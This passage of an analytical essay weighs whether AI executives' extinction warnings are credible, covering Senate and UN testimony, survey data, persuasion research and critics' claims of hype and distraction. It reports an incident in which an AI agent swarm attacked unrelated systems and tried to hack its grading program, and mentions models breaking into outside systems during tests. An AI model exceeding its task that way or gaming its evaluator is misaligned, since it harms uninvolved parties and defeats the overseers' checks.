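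Goldman described the senators as largely friendly and deferential, as their colleagues had been two years earlier. Amy Klobuchar asked about AI "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce, and seemed satisfied when Altman told her that "users are smart". Lisa Blunt Rochester questioned him lightly about OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. Senators had received Altman warmly both when he asked for regulation and when he warned against too much of it, so their courtesy is weak evidence that either message persuaded them.

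### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In the autumn of 2026, the main subject became the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. By Monday 14 September, the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Altman was one of them.

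Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its work.

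Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that worse could follow as AI grew more powerful. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and did not treat this one as a single company's failure.

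This warning is much better than the 2023 statement in one respect, because outsiders can check more of it. It refers to a particular event and gives a date by which something worse might be possible. The step from an expensive attack on the internet to a threat to human survival is still a forecast, which the incident alone can't establish.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

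1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require it of them.
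2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that anyone was complying.

He said that pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm this, not halting training. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce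 the risk.

With this reasoning, Amodei also defends his own record, since he had not signed the pause letter. The reasoning is plausible for research on the models but less convincing for politics, because governments might have used extra time in 2023 to write laws and build expertise, regardless of what the models could do.

Two months later, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that the law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in the essay, as Lotz (2026) reported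 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### The Security Council

On 23 September, eleven days after the September essay, Altman and Amodei addressed a meeting of the UN Security Council that France had convened. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), Bengio was due to speak first, followed by Altman and then, by video, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. By then, Bengio co-chaired a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly had set up.

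Both company heads were blunter than they had been in the Senate. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei said that, if managed poorly, AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He told the Council that the two main risks were misuse, for example to make biological weapons, and loss of control. Immediately afterwards, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks. A listener could take that as relevant evidence or as a sales pitch, and a company head probably cannot discuss his own company's work without that ambiguity.

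According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman said that companies should not build systems unless they could provide strong evidence that people could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This demanding condition applied before a system was built, whereas in 2023 he had mainly discussed tests before release. But it matters a great deal who decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and in the Senate he had at least proposed an agency and outside auditors for that job.

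His requests to the Council were more modest than the condition. He asked for common standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks, quick and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share warnings. Amodei wanted countries to begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards and for systems that would let states verify what advanced models could do.

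Bengio went further, naming concentration of power as a major threat alongside misuse and loss of control and calling for the licensing of advanced AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Altman had made the idea of licensing well known in 2023. To strengthen his case, Bengio also told the Council that the companies themselves admitted the risks were catastrophic. In 2023, by contrast, the scientists' names had probably made it easier for executives to sign the statement.

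Delangue spoke to the Council for a different kind of company. Hugging Face mainly hosts AI models that other people have made, and the incident that had alarmed Amodei was named after it. Delangue's connection was poor, and ABC News mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline.

Altman and Amodei told the Council that a few companies should not decide such matters alone. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco" could not make the most important decisions by themselves if AI was to be democratic. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he pointed out that rival countries had cooperated before when a powerful new technology appeared. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore the company heads "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, replied that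 worries about control did not justify new global governance.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Company heads described the danger more explicitly over time, though not steadily. Altman spoke of significant harm in May 2023, of losing to an authoritarian rival in 2025, and of losing control of the future in 2026. Amodei was more consistent. He warned of biological weapons and loss of control in both 2023 and 2026, but by 2026 he considered loss of control an urgent risk rather than a long-term one.

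Altman described a growing danger, but his proposed remedies did not become stronger. He first proposed a licence that the government could revoke, and later asked the Security Council for standards, reporting and shared information. The venue may explain much of this, since the Council is a poor place to ask for a licensing agency, but it did not deter Bengio. Amodei's proposals became stricter, from testing and auditing in 2023 to legal limits on speed in 2026.

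Neither man offered to give up advanced AI, and both presented its benefits alongside its dangers. In 2023 Altman talked about curing cancer, and in 2026 Amodei told the Security Council about a molecular discovery that might be useful in gene therapy. Both also wanted any serious restraint to cover their competitors. That position fits both a sincere belief that a careful company can't make the world safe by itself and a wish not to lose business.

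The decision to stop also remained largely with the companies. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI would pause if it found something it did not understand, and told the Security Council in 2026 that the company had slowed down before and would do so again. Amodei promised the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary. The embedded evaluators he proposed would make such promises easier to check, but their role was to observe, assess and report, and he did not give them the power to halt a training run.

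## The view that a maker's warning deserves belief

The simplest reason to believe a company head who warns about AI is that he knows his company's models better than outsiders can. Manufacturers also rarely give such warnings. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades disputing the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. If the head of one had said in 1955 that cigarettes might kill his customers, few people would have suspected a sales tactic. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis went further by signing a warning about a risk to everyone, including people who would never use their products.

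### Speakers who argue against themselves

The term "statement against interest" comes from the law of evidence. American courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they can make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary listeners reason this way. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an interview with a convicted criminal, who argued for either tougher or more lenient courts. Other students read the same arguments from a respected official. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for leniency, but he did about as well as the official when he argued for tougher courts. Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion* uses the study to illustrate people's general tendency to trust those who have nothing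 to gain.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken investigated why this happens in an experiment published in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the set-up. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. Major changes risked financial trouble for the company, while gradual ones risked permanently polluting the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech that always favoured the environmental option. The experimenters varied whether participants were told that his past tied him to industry or to environmental interests. They also varied his audience, which was either the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

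The lawyer was more persuasive when his position came as a surprise. If he had environmental ties, participants thought him sincere but suspected that his knowledge was one-sided, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. If he was speaking to environmentalists, participants thought him less sincere because they suspected him of telling them what they wanted to hear, which Wood calls a reporting bias.

She explains both results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. The first, discounting, is that listeners who see another possible cause for a statement are less likely to attribute it to the facts. Lumen Learning, a publisher of open textbooks, gives the example of an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers. The opposite principle, augmentation, is that listeners give extra credit to a statement that goes against the speaker's background or audience, because the facts are the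 best remaining explanation.

People may suspect a company head of saying what suits his investors or a room of senators, or of sincerely overrating his machines after a career among people who expect them to change the world. Participants in the 1978 experiment believed that the environmentalist lawyer was sincere but still discounted what he said. So proof that an executive is sincere would remove only the first suspicion, that of reporting bias.

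The effect also depends on what the listener expected to hear. Someone who expects chief executives to play down the dangers of their products will find the extinction warning surprising and therefore credible, while someone who expects them to exaggerate their products' power will see the warning as another exaggeration. The experiments do not show which expectation is correct, because they measured how far people were persuaded and not whether they should have been.

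Other experiments suggest that the effect has limits. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker the listeners knew nothing about. She also reasoned that listeners might reject a message very far from their own opinion, no matter who delivered it. The participants in the pollution experiment started out neutral, while many people who first heard the extinction warning in 2023 probably thought it absurd.

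### What a warning is worth, in numbers

An invented example can show how much a warning should change a listener's mind. The rule for such cases is Bayes' theorem:

P(risk | warning) = P(warning | risk) × P(risk) ÷ P(warning)

Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that advanced AI poses a grave risk. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 would have the risk and 900 would not. Suppose too that a maker has something to lose by warning, so it would warn with probability 0.5 if the risk were real and 0.1 if it were not. The listener would hear a warning in 50 of the dangerous worlds and 90 of the safe ones. Of the 140 worlds with a warning, 50 are dangerous, so the listener's belief should rise from 10% to about 36%.

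Now suppose that warning also benefits the maker, perhaps by attracting customers or favorable rules. The maker then warns more often in both cases, with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it is not. The listener hears a warning in 80 dangerous worlds and 540 safe ones, so belief rises only to about 13%. The warning is now nearly worthless as evidence, even though the maker is still more likely to give it when the risk is real.

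A listener who cannot tell whether warning is profitable might give each possibility an even chance. The listener's belief should then be about 17%, which is below the midpoint between 13% and 36%. Makers who profit from warning do it more often, so a warning is itself a reason to suspect that warning is profitable.

A maker's silence is also evidence. On the figures for a costly warning, it should lower the listener's belief from 10% to about 6%. Anyone who treats Altman's signature as strong evidence should therefore give some weight to the absence of Mark Zuckerberg's.

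These figures are all illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show that the dispute depends on whether the speaker loses anything by giving the warning. A costly signal is an act that an insincere speaker would lose too much by copying, and only a warning of that kind justifies the larger change in belief.

### Alexander's defence and the surveys of researchers

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects as clearly false three common stories about why company heads warn of extinction: to make their product sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, and to get rules that shut out competitors. He argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the company heads held these views before they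 had companies.

His evidence about independent experts is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless for good. The previous year's survey in the same series had 2,778 respondents, who had published at six leading venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question about extinction.

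| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Alexander's "over half" would thus have held in 2023 for only one of the three wordings. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together, yet in the table the people who answered that version gave higher numbers. Respondents evidently didn't have precise probabilities in mind.

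Alexander's comparison depends on where the respondents worked. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that the median answer in 2023 was at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers. That supports him, though "industry" includes many firms besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A smaller survey gave similar results. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. People in industry were slightly less worried than academics, averaging 3.57 against 3.27, but fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry, too few to show a real difference. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, so specialising in safety seems to predict worry far better than working for a company does.

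Critics have questioned whether *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* reached a fair sample, since only 15% of the researchers invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit working on AI alignment, estimated the possible effect in a comment on the survey. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, he reckoned, the true share who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more would be about 20%, rather than the roughly 40% the survey suggested.

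Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good defence of the median, but a weaker defence of the share of estimates above 10%, which is the figure Alexander uses, because people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

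Other surveys have found lower estimates. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, and a 2022 study on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. In the 2022 study, AI experts gave a median of 3%, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. In related work, college graduates' estimates changed by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

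Alexander is therefore right that the fear is common among researchers who take no money from AI companies, but "just as concerned" fits company employees better than company heads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Amodei's estimate of the probability of doom as 10–25%, well above the median researcher's. He is closer to the most worried academics, Hinton at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%. It puts LeCun's estimate below 0.01%. The figures come from secondary sources, and the people listed may not mean the same thing by "doom".

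Worry had spread further by the autumn of 2026. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a senior employee's view. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave 10% as a minimum, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% of researchers thought slower progress would be best for humanity, and 38% preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping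 frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

This agreement supports the claim more than it supports the executives' credibility. If thousands of researchers already see a serious chance of catastrophe, the public doesn't need Altman to show that the idea is respectable. His opinion also isn't fully independent of theirs, since company heads and academics read the same papers and hire from the same laboratories.

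The executives do not seem to have changed researchers' minds either. Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, before and after the extinction statement. The median answers to the two extinction questions they asked both times stayed at 5% and 10%, and the means moved by about one percentage point. Only about 150 people answered each question in 2022, and the second survey covered more conferences, so the surveys could have missed a modest change. If the company heads made the warning more credible, they probably did so among people who didn't know what researchers thought.

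### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's argument about history is easier to check because the documents are dated. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-profit, with Yudkowsky and others. The transcript runs to 62 pages. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

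By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the company's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. He already worried that companies would neglect safety in an arms race, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article in which Hedley recalls proposing a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

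Altman's record goes back almost as far. In February 2015, he published a blog post containing the warning about human survival that Senator Blumenthal quoted to him in 2023. In a second post that March, he called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not launch until December.

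These documents refute the crudest accusation, that the executives invented the danger once they had something to sell. Amodei's 2026 proposals for coordination among companies and governments also closely resemble the plan that Hedley presented in 2017, when at least one senior colleague saw no commercial use for it. Brockman's reaction would be strong evidence that warnings are bad for business, but the account of it rests on Hedley's memory.

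Early sincerity is still weak evidence of present motives. A person can hold a belief for ten years and decide each time whether to mention it, how strongly to press it, and which remedy to propose. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machines might end humanity, but before the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 he talked mainly about keeping ahead of China. His belief may not have changed between those dates, but what he chose to tell the people who could regulate him did.

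A founder can also profit from a warning he believes. If he is convinced that dangerous AI is coming, he may conclude that careful people ought to build it first, and the same conviction can help him recruit researchers and raise money. Critics would be wrong to call him a liar, but a listener would still be right to discount what he says, because he has a commercial reason to say it.

The longer an executive has held the belief, the less it can come from his private knowledge. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, years before anyone had built a large language model, so he must have reached his view by argument and not by inspecting Anthropic's systems. A lifelong believer would probably warn whether or not the latest model looked dangerous. In the numerical example, his probability of warning would be high in both cases, so his warning would move a careful listener very little even if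 he earned nothing from it. Alexander's best evidence of sincerity thus weakens the claim that company heads deserve belief because they have seen something others have not.

Changes of mind are more informative because listeners can ask what changed and check at least part of the answer. Examples include Bengio's change of mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive and Amodei's about the need for a slowdown.

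### Whether the alleged plots would be foolish

Alexander's claim that the plots would make no business sense has considerable merit. A bank wants dependable software, and a supplier who says that future versions might escape human control is an odd choice. Talk of extinction also gives regulators a reason to intervene, gives lawyers something to quote in court, and may put off good engineers. A company that only wanted attention could find safer ways to get it.

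Companies do sometimes adopt foolish strategies, however, and this one may be less foolish than it looks. Critics think the warnings sell products by making them sound powerful, and that safety rules would hurt small firms more than large ones. But even without a plot, there is reason to doubt the warning, because an executive could warn of extinction and lose almost nothing by it. Alexander has a strong case against a conspiracy but a much weaker one against this doubt.

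Some of the other people he names show the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it was "gambling with our lives", and probably gave up millions. Few people would do that for a belief they did not hold, though a sincere person can give up a lot and still be mistaken. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement kept their jobs, their companies and their plans. Amodei put more at risk when he later called for legal limits on the speed of AI development, because such a law would bind Anthropic, but it would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

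## The view that the warnings advertise AI and divert attention from present harms

Some critics think company heads gain by warning of extinction, and they usually make two claims together. The advertising claim is that a firm which calls its product dangerous also tells buyers and investors that it is powerful. The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI does now, or that people do with it, and from the companies responsible. Such harm includes discrimination, surveillance, fraud and military targeting. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a frightening interview might raise a company's value without displacing reports of wrongful arrests.

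### How a warning could sell AI

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made both claims in 2023 with Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they complained that "end-of-days hype" surrounded many AI firms. They argued that corporate laboratories published reports exaggerating what their models could do, and that people who feared extinction then cited those reports as evidence. Bender made the commercial point again in January 2026, when she told National Geographic that by "AI" companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

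Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, called the AI boom "a gold rush" in a Guardian interview that Fortune (2023) reported a week before the extinction statement. In *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, she mocked the way people talk about artificial general intelligence, as if building it the right way produces a god and building it the wrong way produces the devil. The machine is all-powerful in both cases, so a listener who believes the warning also accepts the advertised claim about how powerful the technology is.

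Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, applied the argument to the warnings of 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replied that a warning could be "both alarmist and advertising". He argued that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction, and that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely "handle some work emails".

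Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, comes closer to alleging a motive when he writes in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents and disaster "generate press and impress potential investors". Evidence of sincerity answers only the accusation about motive. Amodei already had his fears in 2013, so he did not invent them to sell Anthropic's products, but voicing them might still help those products sell.

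Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that talk of extinction helps AI companies recruit by making the work sound important and prestigious, and that it earns money for media companies because it is dramatic. They argue that academics and campaigners can promote the AI companies' interests without meaning to. If so, Hinton's warnings also advertise AI, perhaps more effectively than Altman's, because few people suspect Hinton of trying to sell anything.

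The reasoning fits investors better than customers. Customers can try the model they are buying, but the warnings are mostly about later models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that many Americans who hear that today's AI will transform their lives wonder, based on their own experience, why it gets so much attention. Investors pay for a share of future earnings, so they have more reason to care how powerful later models will be.

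### Warnings before a share sale

Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, when both of their companies were preparing to go public. Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published on 27 September. Her answer was partly political, since midterm elections were approaching, and partly financial. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Burke wrote that the companies had also seen the resignation of Coxon, who had called for a pause, as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they needed fresh capital.

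An Anthropic spokesperson told Burke that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, speaking for OpenAI, said that OpenAI had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Her reply is more relevant because a pause costs money, though a short pause before a share sale can also make a company look careful.

The timing of the warnings is weak evidence by itself that they are advertising. AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before they need more, and Altman was writing about the end of humanity in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

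Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because the company wrote it for investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages dealt with risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

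This is weaker support for Serazio than it first appears, because American law obliges a company to tell buyers of its shares what could go wrong. Anthropic also used those pages for ordinary matters such as its contracts for computing power, and it didn't present the fear of extinction as its own view. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) quotes in full the sentence that drew the most coverage, in which Anthropic reported that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about advanced AI without proper safeguards.

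Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. By his account, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. It therefore advertised the power of its technology but muted the danger, which would be odd if it thought that fear of extinction sold shares. Lawyers' caution may explain some of this, and few investors can have missed Amodei's speeches. But the prospectus is still some evidence that the company found extinction awkward to discuss with investors, the audience that such talk was supposed to impress.

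### Evidence that fear sells

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show two groups of business customers the same product, include a chief executive's warning for only one group, and compare how many in each would buy it. They could also follow valuations or job applications after prominent warnings and compare them with those at similar companies whose heads gave no warnings. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Bristow and colleagues support their list of benefits mainly with journalism and commentary.

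Olson (2026) nevertheless says in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that the strategy has "worked brilliantly". Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, according to figures that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They think ChatGPT's success explains this growth more simply than the warnings do, since it both attracted investors and alarmed people. Investment and fear would then have risen together without either causing the other.

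Lennard (2026), a critic of the companies, acknowledged in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell during the warnings in September 2026. The fall is poor evidence against the claim that the warnings were advertising. The executives were asking for a slowdown, which could reduce orders for chips and data centres whether or not anyone believed in the extinction risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose warnings were supposedly the advertisement, did not yet have publicly traded shares.

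Anthropic went public on 19 November. According to DMNews, it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. The warnings plainly did not scare investors off. The sale does not show whether they attracted any, because nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for if Amodei had kept quiet.

Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials, which found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, also raises a difficulty for this view. The commercials he describes advertise help with organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or composing a eulogy. If fear were "the ultimate sales pitch", as Olson calls it, companies would presumably use some of it in the advertising they pay for.

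Warnings also give a company's opponents something to quote. Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, argued that the people building AI admitted the threat. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the prospectus when she asked regulators to protect investors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who opposes a slowdown, said the listing "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. None of them stopped the sale, but each used a warning from inside Anthropic against the company. This supports Alexander's argument that a plot to profit from fear would be foolish.

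Amodei has also answered the opposite accusation, that his warnings are bad for the industry's image. In an August 2026 comment that Willison (2026) posted on his blog, Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause. He blamed decades of distrust of companies and governments, which he said "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not cure. Both accusations could be true if the same warnings impress investors and put off voters. The claim that the warnings serve as advertising is therefore plausible for investors and weak for ordinary customers, but it is unproven for both groups.

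### Present harms and the people who cause them

Critics who call the warnings a distraction point first to documented harms. Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers cheat workers of wages. They accused the companies of using dubious research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also denied that language models could reason, a claim that has become harder to defend. By October 2026, as Nolan reported, Anthropic was telling investors that its models wrote a large and growing share of its code and increasingly performed its research. But the harms on the list do not depend on how capable the models are, since a face-recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest without being able to reason.

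Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company in May 2023 that Hinton's interviews after leaving Google were an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he had not shown up years earlier, when Gebru and others were taking real risks to stop the corporations' most dangerous impulses. She also thought his fears distracted people from the fact that a handful of corporations controlled the technology. In a later interview with Slate, which Belshaw summarises in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she contrasted the harm that marginalised people suffer now with the harm that might one day reach the powerful. Her objection does not depend on Hinton having something to sell, and it would still partly hold even if he were right about extinction.

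Lennard likewise declines to guess what the chief executives believe, but she writes that the subject of extinction gives them a "highly convenient" way to avoid discussing the damage AI is already known to do. She was suspicious of the timing, because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Marx considers the companies' environmental damage a greater threat than rogue machines.

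Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that "once again we're talking about existential risk" at the expense of dangers that exist today. She gave the example of military AI systems, which "are already used to kill people". Having worked at OpenAI, she is better placed than most critics to know which subjects a company would rather avoid. Her example fits Anthropic less well. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company that wanted to keep surveillance and warfare out of the news would probably have avoided that dispute.

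Some people in the industry also make the distraction claim. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an "absurd use of our time", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also wanted attention to stay on current problems. Dismissing extinction warnings may suit companies that would rather have no rules for future models, just as the warnings may suit other companies. Anyone who discounts Altman's view because of his interests should therefore discount Gomez's and Clegg's views for the same reason.

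Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes a milder case. It accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. Someone can hold this view about priorities without believing that the warnings have distracted anybody.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on individual readers. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and the second was split evenly between Americans and Britons. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose convenient ones after seeing the data.

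One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have.

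As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen at the same time. Those ratings changed as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
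|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant, and only the rise in the first row meets that threshold.

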